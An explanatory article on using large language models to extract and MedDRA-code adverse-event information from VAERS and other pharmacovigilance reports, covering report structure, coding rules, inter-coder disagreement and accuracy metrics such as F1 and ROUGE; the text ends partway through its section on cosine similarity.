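# How reliably do large language models extract structured adverse-event data from medical reports?

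## What is in an adverse-event report, and what has to be extracted?

An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after a vaccine or medicine, whether or not the product caused it. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines and vaccines for harm once they are in use, relies heavily on reports of these events from patients, clinicians and manufacturers. A report usually combines form fields, such as age and vaccination date, with a free-text narrative in the reporter's own words. Analysts can sort and count the fields directly, but before they can do much with a large number of narratives, a person or program has to convert the text into fields and standard medical terms.

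Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, are the newest tools proposed for that work. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) reviewed 83 empirical studies from January 2022 to March 2026 and found them concentrated in extraction and classification. They also separate three terms that other authors often blur. An adverse event needs no causal link to the product. An adverse drug event is harm from medication, including harm from a medication error. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended response for which there is at least a reasonable suspicion that the drug was the cause. Reporters send in adverse events in the widest of these senses, and a program has to find them.

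### Who reports, and why a report does not show causation

In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Two federal agencies have run it jointly since 1990: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, anyone may submit a report, including patients, relatives, clinicians and manufacturers. The law requires healthcare providers and manufacturers to report certain events. All other reports are voluntary, so VAERS is a passive system.

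In VAERS, 85–90% of reports describe relatively minor events, such as fever or a sore arm (VAERS, 2025). The rest meet the legal definition of serious, which covers death, life-threatening illness, a new or prolonged hospital stay, permanent disability and birth defects. VAERS staff follow up serious reports and try to obtain medical records.

VAERS accepts reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the event. Some events would have happened anyway. The patient may have had several vaccines on the same day, or an illness that was already developing, and media attention can increase the number of reports even when the vaccines' effects haven't changed. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often events occur after vaccination, because many events go unreported and the number of people vaccinated is usually unknown.

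Reports can still reveal a real danger. In July 1999, CDC published 15 cases from VAERS of infants who had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an October 2026 opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, published by CIDRAP, recounts the case. The 15 reports were a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new risk and calls for investigation. CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated, and studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then established that the risk was real. An extraction tool that turns "after the vaccine" into "because of the vaccine" therefore adds a causal claim that nobody has checked.

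The number of narratives may well grow. Scott's article describes federal plans from October 2026 to let people file VAERS reports by phone and to pay physicians for reporting suspected vaccine injuries. He objects to the payments because they would bring in claims that a vaccine caused an injury without verifying them. Separately, in March 2026 the FDA opened a dashboard called the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which displays VAERS data beside reports on drugs and other products. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, notes that the VAERS website and reporting requirements did not change.

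### Which parts are already structured

Much of the data in a VAERS report can be extracted without a language model. The table follows the current form, VAERS 2, which dates from 2017. Its length limits come from the public data files.

| Content | Item on the form | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age | 3, 6 | Structured |
| Vaccination date, onset date | 4, 5 | Structured |
| Vaccine, maker, lot, dose number, route, body site | 17 | Structured |
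| Whether the patient has recovered | 20 | Structured |
| Death, hospital stay, disability and other outcomes | 21 | Tick-boxes |
| Description of the adverse event | 18 | Free text, up to 32,000 characters |
| Diagnostic tests and laboratory results | 19 | Free text, up to 32,000 characters |
| Other medications | 9 | Free text, up to 240 characters |
| Allergies, current illnesses, chronic conditions | 10, 11, 12 | Free text, up to 32,000 characters each |
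| Events after earlier vaccinations | 23 | Free text, up to 128 characters |

The form's boxes and the written description don't divide the information cleanly. The form has one onset date, while the description may cover four symptoms that began on three different days. Reporters also put information in the wrong box, or leave the medical history box empty and mention a condition such as asthma in the description.

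Coders working for VAERS currently search items 18 and 19 for adverse events and record each one as a term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), the standard vocabulary for this purpose. A report can have any number of terms. Regulators elsewhere do much the same. The Australian regulator assigns MedDRA terms before a report enters its public database of medicines, according to TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*.

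The published VAERS terms have several limitations as an answer key for a language model. The public file lists them alphabetically, so their order doesn't reflect timing or importance, and it doesn't link terms to the phrases that prompted them. Coders use the MedDRA version current at the time of coding, so similar events from different years can have different terms. The terms generally stay the same even when follow-up brings new information, such as an autopsy result, so they reflect a coder's reading of the report as first received.

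Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports on the same patient, vaccine and dose, which earlier releases left out, so researchers who don't account for them will count some cases twice. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the help page for its online query tool, states that CDC and FDA removed the free text from certain foreign reports at the request of European regulators. The public narratives are therefore mostly American.

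### MedDRA's five levels

*Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) defines the five levels of the MedDRA hierarchy. A Lowest Level Term (LLT) is a synonym, spelling variant or near-synonym that belongs to exactly one Preferred Term (PT), which represents a single medical concept. Related PTs are grouped into High Level Terms, then High Level Group Terms, and finally System Organ Classes, which are broad divisions by body system, cause or purpose.

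Take a patient who writes "fever". MedDRA has that very word as an LLT. From there the path runs:

- LLT: Fever
- PT: Pyrexia
- High Level Term: Febrile disorders
- High Level Group Term: Body temperature conditions
- System Organ Class: General disorders and administration site conditions

Whoever codes the report chooses only the LLT. MedDRA fixes the higher levels in advance, so choosing "Fever" also determines the other four. If a program picks the wrong LLT under the right PT, the mistake doesn't affect counts at PT level, which is the level VAERS publishes. If the PT is also wrong, the error carries into tables built from the data.

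MedDRA version 28.1 (September 2025) has 27 System Organ Classes, 337 High Level Group Terms, 1,739 High Level Terms, 27,163 PTs and 90,471 LLTs, according to LIMSWiki's *MedDRA*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Douglas (2025), in *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025*, puts the number of active LLTs at 81,143, or about three for every PT, so roughly 9,300 are old entries that coders should no longer choose.

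A new version of MedDRA comes out each March and September. RegIntelHub (2026), a regulatory newsletter, reports that the maintainers approved 1,042 of 1,380 change requests for version 29.0, released in March 2026. The number of active LLTs has probably changed slightly since version 28.1, but the task is still to choose among some eighty thousand entries, many of them near-duplicates. A model trained on older text may also choose a term that has since gone out of use.

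Sharma lists patient demographics, numerical test results, and words for frequency and severity as outside MedDRA's scope. A code can record that someone had a headache, but the details that it was mild, came twice a week and followed a blood pressure reading of 150 have to go elsewhere in the record.

### The electronic case report

That somewhere else is the electronic case report. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical rules, publishes a standard called E2B(R3) that fixes the fields of a case report, so that a manufacturer's computer can send a case to a regulator's. The FDA has its own specification on top of this; FDA (2023) leaves much of the detail to the ICH guide. The standard groups its fields under letters:

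- C: the report itself, with its identifier, its dates and the reporter's qualification, for example physician or consumer
- D: the patient, with age, sex, medical history and past drug reactions
- E: the reactions or events, with one block for each
- F: test results
- G: the drugs or vaccines, with dose, dates, lot number and the reason for giving them
- H: the case narrative and comments

Block E matters most here. For each event, it holds the reporter's verbatim wording (element E.i.1.1a), the MedDRA code for that wording at LLT level (E.i.2.1b), the start and end dates, the seriousness criteria and the outcome. Because the wording is kept with the code, a reviewer can compare them and disagree with the coder. The public VAERS files don't pair them this way. They have the whole narrative in one file and a list of PTs in another.

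Some E2B fields can't be filled in just by copying text from the report. For example, the dechallenge outcome records whether the event abated after the patient stopped the product or took less of it. According to the help pages of Veeva, a company that sells drug-safety software, the permitted answers are yes, no and doesn't apply. If a patient writes "quit the pills Monday, rash gone by Thursday", the extractor has to infer that the answer is yes.

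### Extraction and coding are two jobs

Extraction means finding the adverse events and related facts in a narrative. Coding, which research papers also call normalization or linking, means assigning a standard term to an event that has already been found. Many studies cover only one of the two, and readers can't tell which from a headline accuracy figure alone.

*AE-GPT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a clear case of extraction alone. The study used 91 VAERS reports about influenza vaccines, chosen for Guillain-Barré syndrome (a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves) and symptoms that often accompany it. The models had to find and label six kinds of phrase: nervous-system events, other events, investigations such as a lumbar puncture, procedures, social circumstances such as smoking, and expressions of time such as "for 3 days". The task was to extract phrases such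 as "tremors" as written, without matching them to MedDRA entries.

Douglas's system, an entry in a 2025 competition, handled only the coding step. The organizers supplied posts from a patient forum with the relevant phrases already marked, and the system returned a ranked list of MedDRA terms for each phrase. It did not have to determine whether a phrase described something that had happened to the patient.

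Extraction can fail even when coding is accurate. If a coding system is given the word "fever" from the phrase "no fever", it can return the correct code for an event that never occurred. Nor can it supply a term for a symptom that the extraction step missed. The VAERS coders do both steps in one pass and publish only the end result, so a researcher who finds that a model's terms differ from theirs cannot tell from the published terms which step went wrong.

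### One narrative, worked into fields

Here is an invented narrative, short and typical in tone:

> Flu shot Tuesday. Woke up Wednesday with my arm on fire and felt woozy, no fever. Had migraines for years.

Suppose the reporter completed the form on Friday, October 9, 2026, and left every other box empty. A careful human would fill in the fields roughly as follows.

| Field (E2B element) | Entry | Grounds |
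|---|---|---|
| Vaccine as reported (G.k.2.2) | "Flu shot" | Stated; brand and lot unknown |
| Vaccination date (G.k.4.r.4) | October 6, 2026 | Weekday stated, date worked out from the form |
| Event 1, verbatim (E.i.1.1a) | "arm on fire" | Stated |
| Event 1, code (E.i.2.1b) | A term for pain in the arm or at the vaccination site | Judgment |
| Event 2, verbatim (E.i.1.1a) | "felt woozy" | Stated |
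| Event 2, code (E.i.2.1b) | Dizziness, most likely | Judgment |
| Start of both events (E.i.4) | October 7, 2026 | Inferred |
| Outcome of both events (E.i.7) | Unknown | Reporter gives none |
| Medical history (D.7.1) | Migraine | Stated |
| Fever | No entry | Reporter rules it out |

Nearly every row is easy to get wrong. "Fever" is the only proper medical term in the second sentence, so a program that searches for medical words will pick it out, although the reporter mentions fever only to rule it out. Migraine is a real diagnosis, but the patient had it for years before the vaccine, so it belongs under history. It would be an event if the reporter had written "my migraines came back worse". "Had" is also ambiguous, because the migraines may be continuing or may have stopped, and E2B has a field for recording which.

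The onset takes more inference than the table shows. The reporter woke with the pain on Wednesday, so it began sometime between the injection on Tuesday and waking. Wednesday is the sensible entry and gives an interval of one day, but Tuesday night, with an interval of zero, is equally consistent with the words. The report gives no separate time for the wooziness, so its Wednesday onset comes from its place in the sentence. The calendar date also depends on the assumption that "Tuesday" means the most recent one.

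Everyday phrases are a large part of why coding adverse events is hard. Someone coding "arm on fire" has to recognize that the phrase is figurative, then choose between pain in the limb, pain at the injection site and a burning sensation. The wording does not quite settle that choice.

Several fields should stay empty, and "unknown" is a correct answer for each. The reporter gives no lot number or indication of recovery, and does not suggest that the vaccine was the cause.

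### Language models, prompts and open weights

A large language model is a program that builds an answer to the text it is given by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next and adding it. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which its developers set by training it on an enormous quantity of writing. Nobody has to write rules for "woozy" or "on fire", because the training text contains both expressions in contexts that tie them to dizziness and pain. But a model can always produce a likely continuation, so it may fill in "recovered" even when the narrative omits whether the patient recovered. Kim and colleagues count such hallucination, output without a basis in the source, among the common limitations of the studies they reviewed.

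A prompt is the text a user gives the model. For extraction, it normally contains an instruction, the narrative, and perhaps descriptions of the fields or worked examples. Li and colleagues used prompts as plain as "Please extract all the nervous_AE entities in the following note", followed by the report. They also adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment of text. At higher temperatures, the model can extract different fields from the same narrative on different runs.

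Their study used two kinds of model. GPT-4 runs on computers controlled by its maker, OpenAI, so every narrative has to be sent there. Llama 2, from Meta, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it locally. The researchers ran it on their own server with five graphics processors. Both models are old now, but their successors still differ in this way. Many papers call open-weight models "open-source", although developers often publish the parameters without the training data.

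Local models appeal to hospitals and health agencies because unpublished narratives can contain names, dates and medical histories, and a local model can process that text without sending it outside the institution. The institution also decides when the model changes, so a tool it has tested stays the same until then. However, it has to supply the hardware and staff, and test whether the model it can afford to run puts details such as a migraine in the right field.

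## Why do everyday descriptions not match standard medical terms?

MedDRA includes some everyday language. "Fever" maps to Pyrexia, and the LLT "joint inflammation" maps to the PT Arthritis. Lay synonyms cause trouble only when the dictionary lacks them. *Improving MedDRA/J Coding Accuracy with a Fine-Tuned Text Embedding Model* (Wada, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a Japanese example in which the ordinary phrase for "my stomach hurts" matches no entry in the Japanese edition, although the edition contains a term for stomach pain.

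Reporters also describe what happened to them in ways that no list of synonyms could cover, including figurative phrases such as the invented patient's "arm on fire." The patient could easily say whether this meant pain, burning or warmth, but the coder usually has only the text.

Descriptions of lost function are harder still to code because they may not give the cause. A patient who reports "couldn't move my legs" may have had legs that were paralyzed, weak, or too sore to move. Each of these conditions has its own term, and paralysis is far more alarming than soreness. Some phrases of this kind are easier. *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a forum post in which a patient taking a cholesterol drug was "not able to remember things", which the annotators coded as Memory impairment.

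Everyday descriptions can be more or less specific than the terms in MedDRA. Sharma cites patients who felt "fuzzy" or "weird", words too vague for any one term. "Left wrist edema" is more specific than any MedDRA term, so the coder chooses Peripheral edema, which leaves out the wrist. MedDRA distinguishes more than 50 types of headache, but this doesn't help when a patient writes only "headache". Sometimes the right term doesn't exist yet. The version released on March 1, 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025). The maintainers added 68 in an extra release that April.

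One phrase can also describe several events. "My knees and hips ached" describes two, and "and hips" separates the words for the first, "knees ached". Mollá and colleagues removed split phrases like this from their test because they are harder to code. It can also be unclear how many events to record when a diagnosis is reported with its symptoms, as in "shingles, with a burning rash down my side".

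Misspellings can also cause mismatches. "Hypetension" is one keystroke away from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure), so a program that corrects it to the nearest word has an even chance of reversing the meaning. Sharma's slides include a real case of a similar mechanical error, in which automatic coding software turned "Allergic to CAT scan" into an allergy to cats.

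Word matching works poorly on patients' language. Mollá and colleagues ran a standard keyword search over MedDRA as a baseline, and it ranked the right entry first for only about 12% of the test phrases. They deliberately chose phrases that looked unlike known wording, so the figure would be higher on a typical batch of reports.

### Clinicians' wording has its own problems

A Norwegian coder interviewed for *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025) said that high blood pressure is easy to code, but a patient who feels groggy is a bit more difficult. Clinicians tend to name conditions, but they also use abbreviations that have more than one meaning. Sharma lists "MI", which can mean myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or mitral incompetence (a leaking heart valve), and "decreased BS", which can refer to breath sounds,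 bowel sounds or blood sugar. "Glucose of 40" is also ambiguous unless the report gives the units and says whether the sample was blood or urine. Without those details, the coder can record only that glucose was abnormal.

A language model that has the whole narrative can often resolve ambiguous abbreviations from context. If the sentence before "MI" mentions chest pain and a blocked artery, few readers would take it to mean mitral insufficiency rather than myocardial infarction. A coder or model given only the extracted phrase lacks that context.

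Even professionally written text does not always use the dictionary's terms. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, extracted adverse events from official European product information and first looked for a PT with exactly the same wording. When there was none, they used a language model to pick the closest PT. They warn that the closest term is not always equivalent, and that an overall accuracy figure can hide the difference.

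### Lists that link lay and technical words

Several organizations have compiled lists that translate everyday expressions into medical terms. The best-known research resource, the Consumer Health Vocabulary, links such expressions to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the US National Library of Medicine's large collection of medical vocabularies. The UMLS also includes MedDRA, so a program can map a lay phrase to a concept and then to a MedDRA term. The UMLS version of the Consumer Health Vocabulary dates from 2011, so it lacks expressions patients have adopted since, such as "long COVID".

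MedDRA's maintainers publish a Patient-Friendly Term List, a selection of existing terms in plain wording for patients who report directly. It covers a small fraction of the dictionary and helps most on forms where patients pick from a menu. O'Hare and colleagues describe a similar approach for vaccines, in which the maintainers mapped a list of the most frequent events to MedDRA for a World Health Organization reporting form launched in January 2021. People filling in the form could choose an event directly or enter free text.

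Other lists translate medical terms into everyday words. The European Medicines Agency's *Medical Terms Simplifier* (EMA, 2021) helps people who write about medicines replace technical words, for example "alopecia" with "hair loss". That pair works equally well in reverse, but others don't. The entry for akathisia, a movement disorder that some drugs cause, explains it as a constant urge to move. Used in reverse, that entry would label anyone who felt fidgety after a vaccination as having akathisia.

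All these lists lack context. They can link "woozy" to dizziness, but they don't distinguish an arm "on fire" with pain from one "on fire" with heat. They also contain few of the one-off phrasings that are common in real narratives.

A company's own past coding may be the richest source of phrasings that don match standard terms. Wada and colleagues used a database from the Japanese drug company Shionogi. After they removed every pairing already in MedDRA, 45,395 distinct expressions remained in 71,813 pairings with lowest level terms (LLTs), or about 1.6 per expression. Some expressions have several pairings because they describe more than one event, and others probably because coders chose different terms. In a simulated partial-word search of the dictionary, only about half of the right terms appeared in the first 20 results. Adding the company's past pairings to the search helped more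 than switching to a newer language-processing model. Even these expressions are tidier than patients' speech, because staff reworded the original text before entering it.

### The rules human coders follow

The main guide for coders is *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*. A working group of regulators and industry representatives under the ICH writes it and, according to O'Hare and colleagues, updates it with each MedDRA release. Sharma and Garmann and colleagues set out its main rules, which come down to these:

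- Choose the current LLT that most accurately reflects the reporter's words. "Abscess on face" becomes Facial abscess, because plain Abscess would lose the location.
- Code every reported event, whether or not the product seems to have caused it.
- Split a phrase into several terms if that preserves more clinical information.
- Use one term for several body sites if they all lead to the same PT. Itching on the palms, soles and chest is one event, Pruritus.
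- For an existing condition that got worse, code the condition and add a second term for the worsening.
- Treat death and hospitalization as outcomes. If a patient died of a heart attack, the heart attack is the event.
- Select terms for all the information in the report, and add none.

The last rule matters most for language models. Coders may not supply a diagnosis that the reporter did not give, however well the symptoms fit. A clinician who has examined the patient can make a diagnosis, and Sharma's training material encourages reporters to write "myocardial infarction" if that is their diagnosis, rather than list symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness and sweating. If the reporter lists only the symptoms, the coder codes the symptoms.

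Suppose a patient reports, "Ten days after my flu shot my feet went numb, and by the weekend I couldn't move my legs." Guillain-Barré syndrome is a reasonable suspicion, and a language model is likely to produce that diagnosis because its training text often links it with these symptoms, this interval and this vaccine. But coding it would break the rule against adding a diagnosis that wasn't reported. The correct codes are for the numbness and the loss of movement. If the model adds the syndrome, the database gains a case that no clinician diagnosed, and anyone who later counts cases won't be able to tell it from the confirmed ones. The model's guess might be right, but checking it is the job of the people who follow up the report.

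The correct coding changes if the patient adds "the ER doctor thinks it might be Guillain-Barré", because the diagnosis now comes from the report, although it is provisional. The guide's preferred approach is then to code both the diagnosis and the symptoms, because the symptoms will still be accurate if the diagnosis later changes. A prompt that forbids all diagnoses would therefore produce errors too, so the instruction has to depend on who made the diagnosis.

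*Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) explains that coders can record a firm diagnosis alone or with its symptoms. Each organization should pick one approach and keep to it, so two organizations can follow the coding guide faithfully and still produce different terms for the same report of shingles.

The rule against adding information has a drawback. Schroll and colleagues point out that under the guide's 2011 edition, coders had to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration, and an intentional overdose as an overdose, unless the report clearly stated that the purpose was suicide. They argue that this makes suicide attempts much harder to find in trial data. The objection is fair, and similar reasoning applies to any serious condition that patients describe without naming. But guesses about intent or diagnosis would vary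 from coder to coder, and the coded data would not show which entries were guesses.

The opposite mistake is to choose a term that is too mild, which Sharma calls "soft coding". Examples include recording liver failure as raised liver enzymes, or recording a rash when doctors later diagnosed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. Schroll and colleagues describe a notorious case in which a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents reported "emotional lability". Outside scrutiny showed that the investigators had used the term only for patients with suicidal tendencies.

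### How often trained coders disagree

Garmann and colleagues tested how these rules work in practice. They invited all 33 public-sector MedDRA coders in Norway, and 26 took part. Each coded the same 11 descriptions from the national registry, without a list of suggestions. The researchers had agreed on a standard set of PTs for each description, with advice from a MedDRA trainer. The table paraphrases seven of the tasks.

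| What the report described | Standard PTs | Coders who gave all of them (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Itching in three places, no rash | Pruritus | 26 |
| "Ca renis cum met", a clear cell kidney cancer | Clear cell renal cell carcinoma | 25 |
| Low blood pressure on starting anesthesia | Procedural hypotension | 14 |
| "Water in the body", with swollen cheek, eyes and hands | Periorbital swelling, peripheral swelling, swelling face | 9 |
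| Feeling down, moody, tired, worn out and short of energy | Depressed mood, mood swings, somnolence, fatigue, asthenia | 3 |
| Brain hemorrhage after a fall or faint, head trauma uncertain | Syncope, fall, cerebral hemorrhage, head injury | 2 |
| Worsening "low metabolism" with raised thyroid antibodies | Hypometabolism, anti-thyroid antibody increased, condition aggravated | 0 |

Of the 286 answers, 103 (36%) matched the standard exactly. In another 30%, the coder replaced at least one standard term with a different one. In 18%, the coder left terms out without replacing them, and in 6% gave all the standard terms plus something extra. The coders' own difficulty ratings poorly predicted how well they did.

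The 36% partly reflects the study's design. The researchers chose ambiguous descriptions on purpose, and an answer with four terms out of five counted as a mismatch. The coders also didn't know which medicine the reporter suspected, which some said would have influenced their choices. Many of the substitutions were close. Of 152 substituted terms, 100 fell under the same High Level Term as the standard one, such as Hypotension for Procedural hypotension, and only 16 were in a different System Organ Class. A few of those broke the rule on diagnoses. One coder changed peripheral swelling to angioedema, a deeper and potentially dangerous swelling, and two changed a low platelet count to thrombocytopenia.

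The last row of the table casts the most doubt on the standard as an answer key. Twenty of the 26 coders chose Hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, because that is what "low metabolism" means in ordinary Norwegian, while the standard followed the literal English translation. Garmann and colleagues accept that the coders were probably closer to what the reporter meant. The researchers dropped a twelfth description, which included a spot on the forehead resembling skin cancer, because they could not agree on a standard for it.

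In the head-trauma case, some coders held that uncertain information should be left out, while others worried more about losing something important. Garmann and colleagues suggest that organizations state which error they would rather risk. An institution writing a prompt for a language model faces the same choice. If the prompt doesn't specify a preference, the model will handle uncertain information in a way the institution didn't choose.

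Coders agree much more often on cleaner material. Schroll and colleagues found only one study that had compared coders directly, by Tonéatti and colleagues in 2005. Two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial. They chose different PTs for 12% of the events and disagreed on around 5% at higher levels of the hierarchy. After the study had grown to 1,640 events, a medical committee judged about 10% of the codes inaccurate.

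Garmann and colleagues also summarize a 2018 comparison in which FDA experts differed from patient groups on fewer than 3% of more than 3,000 codes. But the experts were reviewing codes already chosen, and it's easier to accept a defensible term than to choose the same one independently.

### What this means for a model's best possible score

If two coders each pick the best term with probability *p*, make their mistakes independently, and never make the same mistake, they will agree on *p*² of events. The 88% agreement in the 2005 study then gives a *p* of about 0.94. A model that always picked the best term would therefore match either coder about 94% of the time, differing only when the coder was wrong, while a model as accurate as the coders would match them 88% of the time. Real coders share some mistakes, so the committee's 10% inaccuracy rate may be a better guide, and it would put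 a perfect model at about 90%.

Those numbers come from trial events that clinicians had written up. The limit for patients' narratives is probably lower, and the Norwegian results suggest it could be far lower for the vaguest ones. A model's score can also be too high. The competition run by Mollá and colleagues had 74,359 MedDRA terms to choose from, too many for a person to search unaided, so the organizers used several models to suggest candidates and a language model to filter them and give reasons. The annotators could choose other terms, but where two were equally defensible, they may well have chosen the suggested one. A system similar to those models would then score higher because it tends to choose the same terms.

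An answer key that several coders have discussed and agreed on removes many individual mistakes and raises the limit on a model's score. It won't fix cases like "low metabolism", where the panel may have misread the reporter. Researchers can't work out the limit from the published VAERS terms alone, because these don't include a second coder's answers. They would need to have a second person code a sample of the same reports, then compare the model's score with that person's.

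## How is the accuracy of an extraction measured?

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct, using a rule for what counts as a match. Both the standard and the rule affect the score. The example below scores 0.33 under one rule and 0.67 under another, so a figure such as "90% accurate" means little without the counting method.

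### Precision, recall and F1

An event in the model's output that matches the reference is a true positive (TP). An event that appears only in the output is a false positive (FP), and one that appears only in the reference is a false negative (FN). Li and colleagues scored their VAERS extractions with the three usual measures:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

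Suppose a reference lists ten events and a model returns eight, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A model that returned only one event, correctly, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

F1 treats a missed event and an invented one as equally bad. A safety office may consider one worse than the other, so it needs to see precision and recall separately. The score also depends on whether researchers pool all the events or score each report and then average. In *SYMPCODER*, a set of 487 annotated VAERS reports (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the median report has five labeled symptoms and the report with the most has 105. Pooling the events gives that one report as much weight as 21 typical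 ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right, suits fields with exactly one answer per report, such as whether the patient recovered. It doesn't suit open-ended extraction, because nobody can count all the phrases that a model correctly left out. Even for single-answer fields, it can make a model look better than it is. If 90 of 100 patients recovered, a program that always answers "recovered" is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each possible answer, is only 50%.

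### When a phrase counts as found

Researchers call a marked stretch of text a span. Under strict matching, the model's span must begin and end exactly where the annotator's does, while under relaxed matching the two only need to overlap. If an annotator marked "my arm on fire" and the model returned "arm on fire", the result is a false positive and a false negative under strict matching, but a correct extraction under relaxed matching.

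The choice between strict and relaxed matching can change a score by ten points or more. *Concept Extraction to Identify Adverse Drug Reactions in Medical Forums* (2015) lists results for two systems from earlier competitions. One had an F1 of 0.75 under strict matching and 0.87 under relaxed matching, and the other had 0.81 and 0.91.

People also disagree on where a phrase begins and ends, which is a good argument for leniency and the reason *Distilling Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Extraction* (2023) uses relaxed matching as its main measure. But under relaxed matching, one shared word can be enough for an extraction to count as correct. In an example from *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024), "Cook sold his Texas" counts as a correct extraction of the name "Tim Cook". In a VAERS report, "muscle strength" could count as a match for "muscle strength decreased",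 even though it omits the word that makes it a symptom.

Papers also define "relaxed" differently. The rule in *TAB-PO* (2026) uses two tests, whether one span contains the other and whether their shared words make up at least 60% of the distinct words in the two spans combined. "Cook sold his Texas" would fail both. Strict and relaxed scores tend to rise and fall together, according to *Extensive Evaluation of Transformer-based Architectures for Adverse Drug Events Extraction* (2023), so the choice matters less for ranking systems within one study, but it matters a great deal when comparing a relaxed F1 from one paper with a strict F1 from another.

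### One output, several scores

Span matching doesn't work when the reference consists of dictionary terms, which may not appear in the narrative. Suppose the reference terms are Pyrexia, Dizziness and Injection site pain, and the model outputs fever, dizziness and arm pain. The first two are right. The third is arguable, because the patient may have meant soreness at the injection site or an ache down the whole arm.

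If the phrases have to match letter for letter, only "dizziness" counts, and precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

ROUGE, a family of measures that researchers developed to grade automatic summaries, compares words instead of whole phrases. Ghali, Farrag and colleagues (2024), in *GAMedX*, applied two versions of it to VAERS reports:

- ROUGE-1 counts the words the two texts share, in any order. Precision divides that count by the number of words in the output, and recall divides it by the number in the reference.
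- ROUGE-L replaces the count with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Here the output has four words and the reference has five. They share "dizziness" and "pain", so ROUGE-1 precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.44. The two shared words appear in the same order in both, so ROUGE-L gives the same scores. If the model had listed the same events as arm pain, fever, dizziness, the longest common subsequence would be one word and the ROUGE-L F1 would fall to 0.22, although the order of the list has no medical meaning.

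Now suppose someone codes both lists to Preferred Terms before comparing them. "Fever" becomes Pyrexia, and "arm pain" becomes Pain in extremity.

| How the lists are compared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phrases, exact wording | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L on the original wording | 2/4 | 2/5 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-1 after coding | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Preferred Terms | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
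| Preferred Terms, with a reviewer accepting arm pain | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

The Preferred Term (PT) rows come closest to what a safety analyst wants to know, because analysts count events at that level. *From narrative descriptions to MedDRA* (2016), a test of an automatic coding program called MagiCoder, used PTs so that two Lowest Level Terms for one event would not count as an error. Comparing at PT level loses some detail, and Schroll and colleagues point out that it can merge two medically different events.

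ROUGE gives "fever" a score of zero against the reference "pyrexia", although the two words mean the same thing. This mismatch is normal in VAERS. When He and colleagues marked the phrases behind the term Pyrexia, they found "fever" 102 times and "pyrexia" nine times. Worse, ROUGE can score a contradiction above a correct synonym. Against the reference "fever", "no fever" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67, while "pyrexia" has zero.

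*RadSEM* (2026) measured this fault on radiology reports by comparing versions that omitted the abnormal findings with versions that reversed them. Reversal is the worse error, but it reuses the abnormal words. ROUGE-1 scored the reversed version higher 61% of the time, and ROUGE-L 56% of the time.

### Accuracy within the first k suggestions

Many coding tools return a ranked list of terms for each phrase. Researchers score these tools by accuracy at k, the share of phrases for which the right term is among the first k suggestions. If a tool answers "arm on fire" with Burning sensation, then Pain in extremity, then Injection site pain, and the reference is Pain in extremity, the answer counts as correct only when k is 2 or more. The 12% for Mollá and colleagues' keyword baseline was accuracy at 1. In the simulated dictionary search by Wada and colleagues, accuracy at 20 was about 50%.

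Accuracy at k never falls as k grows, so k should match how people will use the tool. Accuracy at 10 is reasonable if a coder picks from a menu of ten, but a tool that writes codes straight into a database should be judged by accuracy at 1.

Coding scores also depend on which events are scored. If a system finds 10 of 100 events and codes nine of them correctly, its coding accuracy is 90% on the events it found, but it has correctly coded only 9% of all events.

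### Cosine similarity, and its opposite fault

Ghali and colleagues thought ROUGE unfair to models that have to turn everyday language into medical terms, so they added a measure of meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

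The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding numbers, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

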